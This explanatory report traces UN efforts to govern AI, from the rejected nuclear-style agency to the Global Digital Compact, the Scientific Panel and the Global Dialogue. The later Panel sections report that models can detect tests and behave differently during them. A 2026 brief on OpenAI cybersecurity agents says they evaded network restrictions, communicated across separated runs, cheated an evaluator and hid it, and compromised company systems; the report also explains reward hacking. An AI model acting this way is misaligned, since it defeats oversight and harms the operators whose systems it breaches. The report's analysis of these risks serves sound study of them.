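None of the seven bodies could inspect an AI developer or stop it doing something dangerous. In June 2023 Guterres had seemed to want a body with those powers, telling reporters he would be favourable to an AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). The idea came from AI executives. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reports that OpenAI thought such an agency could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check that developers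 met safety standards and track the use of computing power.

Guterres added that he could not set up the agency alone. A month later he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. According to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI’s Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*, he now named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC as possible models. The IAEA inspects, ICAO sets standards and the IPCC only assesses research. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency.

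The IAEA, which opened in Vienna in 1957, rests on a bargain in which a state promises not to turn its nuclear material into weapons and in return gets help with nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration with visits, cameras and seals. If a state breaks the agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Advisory Body counted 182 states with such agreements.

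The five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons and accept nuclear inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI agency on the same terms would have full access everywhere except in the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Even if those two countries agreed to inspections, each could veto any penalty against itself.

The Advisory Body had different reasons for not recommending an agency. It wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also thought the nuclear comparison was poor. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, much of which states control, and are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI is a loose term for many technologies spread across companies and countries, and turning them into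 weapons may not be expensive or conspicuous.

This argument is strongest for the use of AI, because a person who misuses a model needs little more than a computer, and no inspectorate could watch everyone who might do so. It is weaker for training the most capable models, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI's suggestion of tracking computing power was aimed at this kind of training. The Advisory Body had itself used the location of large computing clusters to show who could build AI.

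Parts of other models appealed to the Advisory Body's members. ICAO's standards work because a country can keep out aircraft that do not meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, has no treaty, but its members review one another and a bad review damages a country's reputation. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and talent for research. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the UN*, had warned the previous October that people were proposing both a CERN and an IAEA for AI although the two do quite different jobs, and had urged the UN to compare the options systematically. The Advisory Body did compare them, but only in a few pages at the end.

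*Governing AI for Humanity* did not propose an international AI agency for the time being, but it listed signs that might justify one later: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and indications of "superintelligence". Such an agency might set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their obligations. The report gave no measurable definition of these signs. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question and left any decision to governments.

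The members also acknowledged that AI moves so fast that a response may come too late if the world waits for a threat to emerge. Their own precedents support this objection to waiting. Governments began to restrict chemical weapons at The Hague in 1899 but agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectors, only in 1993. Supporters of an early start can argue that governments should design an inspectorate before they need it. The Advisory Body answered that scientific assessments and regular talks would give enough warning, which assumes that governments could then build an agency quickly.

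Artigas still opposed an agency that November, according to *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency* (Burleigh, 2024), which was reported from a business conference in New York. Guterres had already accepted the lighter plan, giving the final report's recommendations his full support when it came out, according to The Independent. Fifteen months earlier, he had spoken in favour of an agency.

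## Getting governments to agree: the Global Digital Compact

The Advisory Body could only make recommendations, so Guterres needed governments to agree on a text that would give a scientific panel and a dialogue the backing of all 193 member states. He had in mind the Global Digital Compact, which he had proposed before the Advisory Body existed, in *Our Common Agenda*, published by the United Nations in September 2021. The compact was to set out shared principles on internet access, personal data, human rights online and misleading content. AI came last in the proposal, in a single sentence saying that the compact could also promote regulation of AI to keep it in line with shared global values.

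Guterres wanted governments, companies, civil society and the UN to agree on the compact together at a Summit of the Future in September 2023. Governments moved the summit to 2024 and kept the decision on the compact for themselves. Companies and civil society could comment during the process and endorse the finished text.

Guterres explained the idea in detail in the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), issued in May, six months after ChatGPT's release. AI now had its own chapter. He complained that companies were racing to sell AI before anyone had properly assessed the consequences, and thought it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He asked governments to start a joint research effort with industry on making AI safe, and to set up an advisory body, which he himself appointed that October.

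Some of his other suggestions went further than anything the Advisory Body later recommended. He suggested that governments consider requiring a minimum share of AI investment to go to governance and to keeping AI systems in line with human values. He also suggested they consider a fund for research on existential risks, and bans on uses of AI that cannot be justified under human rights law. He wanted governments and developers to commit to recording and reporting cases of harm. None of these ideas was in the AI chapter of the first draft that governments negotiated.

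### The American and Chinese resolutions

On 21 March 2024, before that draft came out, the United States persuaded the General Assembly to adopt its first resolution devoted to AI. More than 120 states co-sponsored the resolution, and it passed without a vote. It covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development, outside the military domain. It encourages states to promote testing of AI systems before release and calls on them not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

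China led a second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote and with more than 140 co-sponsors. It aims to help developing countries build their own AI skills, infrastructure and research. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, and was adopted while the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, describes the two resolutions as the first truly global efforts at the UN towards regulating AI. "Regulating" overstates what they do, since neither resolution binds any state. They were useful to Guterres because they showed that the two leading AI powers could each accept a text written by the other. They also gave diplomats language to reuse, and the American phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy"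 was in the first draft of the compact eleven days later.

### What happened to the drafts

The president of the General Assembly had chosen two ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, as co-facilitators of the negotiations, according to a letter from the UN General Assembly (2024). They chaired the talks and wrote the drafts. Public consultation had been under way since February 2023, with 15 meetings and over 5,000 participants, according to slides in *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

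The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, proposed a scientific panel on AI that would report every six months, give early warning where necessary, and help develop common definitions and methods of assessment. It also proposed a yearly dialogue on AI that would include experts from companies, universities, civil society and the government institutes that test AI for safety. Guterres would set up a global fund with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025.

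Over the next three months, most of these details disappeared. The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, released in May 2024, still had the panel issuing reports but no longer specified how often. The second revision, in June, made the reports annual. The third, *GDC Rev 3* of 11 July, did not mention reports.

The dialogue changed with each revision. In May the co-facilitators turned it into an "International Contact Group" of government officials responsible for AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. In June they made it a dialogue again, now among member states, and in July they opened it to "all relevant stakeholders" but removed the word "annual". They kept the fund's 100 million dollar figure in May, dropped it in June, and by July had replaced the fund with a request for "innovative financing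 options".

Governments also dropped a commitment on safety. The May and June drafts would have had them support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management", but the July draft committed them only to sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. Two years later, Guterres asked them for a risk management framework.

Successive drafts also weakened the description of the UN's role in governing AI, from "central" in April to "vital", then "critical", and finally "important". Some changes strengthened the compact. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists a new goal of transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, and that goal stayed in the text.

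The co-facilitators put the July draft under a silence procedure. Governments have 72 hours to object, as the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* explains, and the text stands if none do. Several governments objected. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), civil society groups complained that this draft, unlike the earlier ones, had not been public. According to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, from Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, more than ten states broke the silence at some point before the summit.

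An unofficial copy of a fourth revision appeared on 28 August. The DNS Research Federation, which studies internet policy, found that much of the rewording was in the passages on internet governance. For example, the revision changed a statement that internet governance "must remain" global to one that it would "continue to be" global. The AI provisions that governments adopted in September are close to those of July, so the hard bargaining over them was largely finished by July.

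### Russia's amendment

Governments were to adopt the compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a declaration with 56 promised actions on subjects from climate to peace and security. Blocking the pact would therefore also have blocked the compact.

*At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*, an AP story carried by ABC News, reports that the outcome was so uncertain when the General Assembly met on 22 September 2024 that Guterres had three speeches ready, for approval, rejection and confusion. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said that nobody was happy with the pact and proposed an amendment, whose co-sponsors included Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. According to the United Nations (2024), the sponsors wanted the text to rule out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and to put talks between governments first, which would have played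 down the role of companies and civil society.

Voting down that amendment would have been awkward, since its wording on sovereignty resembled Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, avoided the problem by moving that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The Assembly's rules allow two delegations to speak for such a motion and two against, followed by an immediate vote. Mexico and Cameroon supported Congo. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the amendment fell without a vote on its content.

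The seven were Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia abstained. The Assembly never voted on the pact itself. Its president declared the pact adopted by consensus, with the compact attached. 1lurer (2024), an Armenian news site, incorrectly reported that the seven had voted against the pact.

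Vershinin then said that Russia was distancing itself from the consensus on both documents, which put its disagreement on record but did not undo the decision. TASS quotes objections about disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office, but none about AI.

### What governments agreed on AI

The AI chapter of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is the last of five and has 14 short paragraphs.

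- Paragraphs 50 and 51: Governments want a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" in which all countries have equal representation. They see an urgent need to assess what AI may do to development and to people's rights.
- Paragraphs 52 and 53: They promise to respect human rights law and to take account of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. They will help developing countries to build AI capacity, and deal with harm to jobs and the environment.
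- Paragraphs 54 and 55: They give the UN an important role alongside other efforts, and undertake to promote scientific understanding, compatible national approaches and human oversight.
- Paragraph 56: They commit to creating a scientific panel with balanced geographical representation, which will assess impacts, risks and opportunities. They also commit to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the margins of existing UN meetings.
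- Paragraph 57: They ask the president of the General Assembly to appoint two new co-facilitators, from a developed and a developing country, to work out the terms for both.
- Paragraph 58: They call on standards organisations to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.
- Paragraph 59: They will promote AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity.
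- Paragraphs 60 to 62: They encourage partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and computing power, using existing UN channels and cooperation between developing countries.
- Paragraph 63: They encourage investment, mainly from companies and philanthropists, and ask Guterres for options for voluntary financing.

Governments limited the whole compact to the "non-military domain". In the next negotiation, a July 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) set the same limit for the new scientific panel and the dialogue. The panel would not assess AI for military purposes, although Guterres had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2018.

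The compact places no binding duty on companies either. In a chapter on online information, governments call on technology companies to label AI-generated material, among other measures, but compliance is voluntary. Governments also did not promise to impose duties through their own laws. They did not agree on testing advanced models before release, reporting serious incidents or limiting what developers may build.

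### The seven recommendations, one by one

The table compares the wording of the Advisory Body's recommendations with what governments accepted.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | What governments accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | An "independent international scientific panel on AI" with an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | An independent, multidisciplinary panel to "promote scientific understanding"; no reports or dates mentioned | Adopted, with the details postponed |
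| Policy dialogue | A "twice-yearly" dialogue, where states could also share serious AI incidents | A Global Dialogue "involving governments and all relevant stakeholders"; no frequency, nothing on incidents | Adopted but weakened |
| Standards exchange | A new exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards and find gaps | A "call on" existing standards organisations to collaborate | Weakened; the new body dropped |
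| Capacity development network | A network of "United Nations-affiliated" centres offering expertise, computing power and data | Encouragement for "international partnerships" and use of existing mechanisms | Weakened; the network dropped |
| Global fund | "A global fund for AI to put a floor under the AI divide" | A request for voluntary financing options that take the fund proposal into account | Postponed |
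| Data framework | Definitions, principles and common standards for AI training data | A working group to discuss data governance in general and report to the Assembly by its 2026–27 session | Postponed; the focus on training data dropped |
| AI office | An office in the Secretariat for AI, reporting to the Secretary-General | A request for a proposal for an office on digital technology, built on the technology envoy's office | Postponed and broadened |

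Every recommendation survived in some form, but governments adopted only two, the panel and the dialogue. These cost the least and left every state free to do as it liked afterwards.

"Adopted" here means only that the texts match, not that governments were following the Advisory Body's advice. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the recommendations with inspiring the compact, but the panel, the dialogue and the fund were all in the April draft, more than five months before the final report. The body's interim report of December 2023 and its meetings with governments may have had some influence. The same ideas are at least as likely to have reached both the Advisory Body and governments from the same people, since Gill's office ran the body's secretariat and was Guterres's main source of advice on digital policy.

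### Why consensus weakens a text

When diplomats seek consensus, any government can hold up the whole text over one sentence. The co-facilitators therefore look for wording that no government dislikes enough to block, though few may have chosen it. Precise promises are the most likely to be cut or weakened, because they are much easier to object to than phrases such as "financing options" or "scientific understanding". A potential donor can object to a figure of 100 million dollars, and a government that fears awkward findings can object to a report every six months.

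Postponing decisions helps in a similar way. Governments that disagreed about how the panel should work could still agree to create one and leave its composition and duties to another negotiation. This produces a written agreement quickly, but governments face the same disagreements later.

The co-facilitators sought consensus, accepting a weaker text to keep the support of the states that mattered most to it. The Assembly could have put a stronger text to a vote, and with 143 states prepared to defend the pact against Russia, that text might well have passed. But the Assembly could not have made states that voted against it pay into a voluntary fund or hand over information about their companies, and on AI, a text that the United States or China had opposed would have been worth little.

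### Does a non-binding compact matter?

Supporters can point out that governments finished the job they had set themselves for the Assembly's 79th session two weeks before it ended. On 26 August 2025 they adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which sets up both the panel and the dialogue and cites the compact in its opening lines. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called this a "timely and substantive step" when consensus was hard to find.

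Guterres could have appointed scientists on his own authority, but a successor could have dismissed them, whereas a panel that the General Assembly creates belongs to the member states. The compact also covered the many countries that AI initiatives outside the UN had left out. A treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate, and the countries with the most advanced AI could have stayed out of it. Governments agreed to review the compact in 2027, when critics can ask what those governments have done.

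The argument against treating governments' agreement as evidence of political will is that they had made the text easy to agree to. As the drafts changed, governments kept the promises that required little of them and removed or postponed those that would have cost money or restrained someone. Alison Gillwald, who heads the think tank Research ICT Africa, saw a "significant erosion" of equity and redress in the final version, in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports that the text became vaguer as negotiators sought consensus. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, told AFP that the wider pact had some good ideas but was not the "revolutionary document" that Guterres had called for, according to Kyiv Post.

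A critic could add that the compact may have done some harm by letting governments appear to govern AI while developers carried on as before. This is hard to test, and it is unclear what the compact displaced, since no government seems to have been about to accept binding rules at the UN in 2024.

The supporters have the better argument about institutions, because the panel and the dialogue now exist and their mandate comes from the compact. The critics are right that the summit left companies with no new obligations. Even the institutions were only a promise in September 2024, when governments had not agreed how many scientists would sit on the panel, who would choose them or who would pay.

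## Setting up the Scientific Panel on AI

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those questions, since the compact had called for one developed and one developing country to do so. The talks in New York took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), saw the consensus as a sign of broad international support. Six months later, however, the Assembly needed a vote to decide who would sit on the Panel.

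The drafts show governments gradually extending the compact's non-military limit to the Panel. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) merely recalled that the compact covered the non-military domain. A draft of 24 June said that the resolution itself would not cover military AI. The draft of 17 July applied the limit to the Panel's own activities, and this stricter wording stayed in the final text. The Panel has followed this limit closely, leaving autonomous weapons and the misuse of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain out of its first report.

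### The terms

These are the main terms for the Panel in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025):

- Members: The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- Selection: The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. He must balance expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate.
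- Conflicts of interest: Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so.
- Work: The Panel analyses existing research and publishes one summary report a year, with thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary.
- Leadership: The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
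- Contact with governments: The co-chairs present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue and can update the Assembly up to twice a year.
- Review: The Assembly may decide whether and how the Panel continues when it reviews the compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, members may write that AI models can detect when someone is testing them, and describe what outside testing would reveal, but they cannot tell governments to require such testing.

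Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for the panel and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to Gill's office, and asked Guterres to draw on the whole UN system. In practice, Gill coordinates the secretariat, with drafting staff from the United Nations University and rapporteurs from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO.

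The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance the scientists' independence with political legitimacy. The resolution did not include this proposal and gives nobody outside the Panel a formal right to review the Panel's text.

### From 2,600 candidates to 40

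There were more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres said that the ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office had reviewed them, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. He announced his list of nominees on 4 February 2026. Gill told reporters that the nominees had internationally recognised expertise in AI and related fields, Channel Africa reported.

The 40 people on the list have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows. Terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

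The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said it would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the Panel in principle but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Britain and the EU stressed independence and scientific rigour, while China wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

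Lovelace's first objection does not fit the resolution well, since countries cede no authority over AI to a panel that is not even allowed to recommend policy. Her second objection is stronger. Guterres had to publish his criteria, but the resolution did not require him to explain why he preferred one candidate to another, and the Assembly voted on the 40 as a group.

The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, the other members include academics, officials, and people from companies and civil society.

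Guterres explained what he wanted from the Panel's members in his keynote at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February, a week after the vote. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) transcribes the speech, in which he said that shared evidence must replace "hype and fear" and urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to the Panel's work. The next day he said that science-based governance of AI was "not a brake on progress" and could make progress safer and more widely shared, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). He also said that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". That is a lot to ask of a body that reviews other people's research. It can report whether methods of controlling AI work, but someone else has to invent them and companies have to use them.

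### The first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce a report. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They reviewed published studies and did no experiments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its report preliminary and published it on 1 July, five days before the co-chairs presented it to governments in Geneva. A full report is due in 2027.

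Its central finding is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Models now score almost perfectly on many older tests, so these no longer show which of the strongest models is better. Some models may have memorised the answers. Others can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a reassuring result may be unreliable. The members found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves) will follow instructions.

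Companies also know far more about these systems than governments do. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see only the results that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. In 2025 private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent.

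Much of the report deals with people whom AI serves badly. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test AI for a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Members concluded that such systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language unless they have been adapted and tested for it.

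The Panel was more positive about single-purpose tools used where supporting services exist. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network treated those who needed it. An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows how much design matters. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better at mathematics practice than students without AI, and students with a tutor that gave only guided hints did 127 percent better. The students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, but the guided hints greatly reduced this harm.

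The Panel's members said they did not know whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy. They cited a fall of roughly 15 percent in the relative employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark. Economic forecasts ranged from very small productivity gains over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages. The Panel could not say how much AI raises the risk that someone deliberately causes a pandemic. It could also say little about whether the more than 40 types of AI rules and standards work, because hardly anyone measures their effects.

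This leads to what the Panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may be too late. The members did not resolve the dilemma, and perhaps could not have done so without becoming prescriptive.

The report makes it hard to tell where the Panel's 40 members disagreed with one another. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. It does not name dissenters or identify the points in dispute. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and the report does this for other people's research. Readers might have learned as much from a few lines on disagreements among the members themselves, who come from very different fields.

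The short timetable led to errors in the executive summary. It says that automated laboratories make the discovery of materials more than ten times faster, but the body of the report says only that they produce more than ten times as much data. The summary also compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the body uses 1940 and covers only the United States. These mistakes do not affect the main findings, though an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

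News coverage made the Panel's warning sound firmer than it was. Johnson, writing for UN News, dated it to June and reported that the Panel had warned AI could "cause catastrophic harm". That phrase comes from Bengio's statement in the United Nations press release, where he said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause such harm. The report itself says that the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In Geneva, Guterres drew three warnings from the report, about speed, concentrated power and truth.

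In places the members came close to prescribing policy. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" was to regulate the design of systems that persuade people, not only the content those systems produce. They also suggested that the Global Fund for AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help poorer countries, and called a UN platform a "promising option" for talks with developers. The Panel may well be right, but Gill, who runs its secretariat, is also Guterres's envoy, and a scientific body with that connection should be careful about endorsing the Secretary-General's projects.

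### The September brief on loss of control

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, two days before Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. The brief covered an incident at OpenAI that also affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of a second company, and no human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an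 independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer.

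The members traced the first condition to training. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and it may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also interfere with the scoring itself, which they call reward tampering. A more capable model is better at finding ways to do either and at concealing it, so the Panel did not find it very reassuring that people had managed to stop these agents.

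The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. It makes no recommendations and presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options. On this point the panel kept to its mandate more closely than in July. The press release was less restrained and said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

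In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the brief's choice of case, its framing of that case, its remedies and the Panel's lack of openness. They thought the brief treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery for engineers to solve and set aside established rules on corporate liability.

The Panel had partly anticipated this, since it named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release. A company also controls Bengio's third condition, the environment. So the two sides disagree less about what happened than about what deserves attention. Tucker and colleagues have a practical point, because courts and regulators already know how to deal with a negligent company, and nobody yet knows how to train an agent that never acquires unwanted goals. But stricter liability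 would not by itself give a company a way to control agents that understand its safeguards and can plan around them, and the Panel had good reason to ask whether today's safeguards would still work against such agents.

### A climate panel for AI?

AFP wrote that the Panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate change. However, the Panel works quite differently from the IPCC and more closely resembles the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs.

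| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Two UN bodies, for weather and the environment, 1988 | Countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit, 2023 |
| Experts | Secretary-General recommends 40; Assembly appoints them | Governments elect the leadership; hundreds of scientists write | More than 100 contributors, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD |
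| Final say on the text | The members | Governments, line by line for the summary | The experts |
| Pace | A report every year, and briefs | Several years for each full assessment | Roughly yearly |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Climate science, effects and ways to limit warming | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |

In the IPCC, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists. They also approve the outline and review the drafts, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank that considered the IPCC as a model for a panel on drug-resistant infections. This gives governments a stake in the findings and makes it awkward for them to dispute in negotiations what they have already approved. It also brings politics into the assessment. The IPCC tries to limit this by avoiding recommendations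 and by having a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

The Panel's members do not need any government's approval to publish, so they were able to cite a study of 37 countries in which AI models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. Delegates from some of those countries would probably have fought to remove that sentence. The drawback is that no government has accepted the report. The Panel can present its findings to 193 states, but any of them may reply that these are the opinions of 40 individuals.

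The IPCC's reports also get much more outside review. Its authors respond to every comment on their drafts, and the comments and responses are published, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*. The Panel described its first report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that most of its outside review is still to come.

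### Objections to the design

The most obvious objection to the Panel is that it duplicates existing work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) had already assessed the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI in February. The Panel relied heavily on that report, citing it for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that the public largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety. It also listed the report twice among its references.

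The Panel replied that other assessments have a limited geographical mandate, cover one sector or lack continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body tasked with assessing AI regularly. This is a good answer for languages, farming, schools and jobs in poorer countries, where the Panel has something to add, but it is weaker for the safety of the most advanced models. On that subject, the second report mainly brings the same science to governments that had no part in the first, and the two are not independent opinions because Bengio is in charge of both.

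The Panel has so far been faster than critics might expect of a UN body. It published its first report less than five months after the Assembly appointed it, and the September brief about two months after the incident. By comparison, the IPCC's last full assessment took from 2015 to 2023 and needed more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers (Geden, 2025). AI would have changed greatly in that time. The Panel may have more trouble with quality than with speed, since it released the brief as an unedited advance version.

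A more serious worry is that members may be chosen for political reasons. Governments could nominate candidates, Guterres drew up the list, and the Assembly voted on it. But members have promised not to take instructions from any government or anyone else, and nobody can overrule what they write. The limit of two members per nationality also keeps the United States and China from dominating the Panel.

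The members' financial and professional interests are harder for outsiders to judge because the resolution requires donors' contributions to be made public, but not members' disclosures. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the first report. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* found it awkward that three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about concentrated power. It noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence.

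In a Byline Times investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) then reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems the Panel assesses. These ties do not prove that anyone influenced a finding, and the September brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But the Panel could answer most of this criticism by publishing each member's declaration, which would not require a new resolution.

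The hardest objection to answer is that the Panel has no access to company data. Its members may only analyse existing research and cannot make a developer hand over test results, incident logs or models. The United Nations University (2025) compared the Panel with other scientific bodies and recommended drawing on private companies' knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. In New Delhi, Guterres asked companies to share this knowledge, but they can refuse.

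Even without such powers, the Panel had detailed evidence for its September brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened and METR had investigated independently. If a company kept a similar incident to itself, the Panel might never learn of it. The members noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. To change that, governments would have to require companies to report incidents.

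## Bringing all countries together: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The August 2025 resolution that created the Scientific Panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments can discuss the Panel's findings. All 193 member states may attend, along with companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups. Like the Panel, the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. It cannot require companies to do anything, including report incidents, and its sessions end without a decision by governments.

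### How the Dialogue works

According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), governments wanted a place where they could discuss international cooperation and share what they had learned, to help development and narrow digital divides. Each session of the Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside an existing UN conference, in Geneva one year and New York the next. Ministers and other heads of delegation give speeches, the Panel's co-chairs present their report, and smaller groups discuss set themes.

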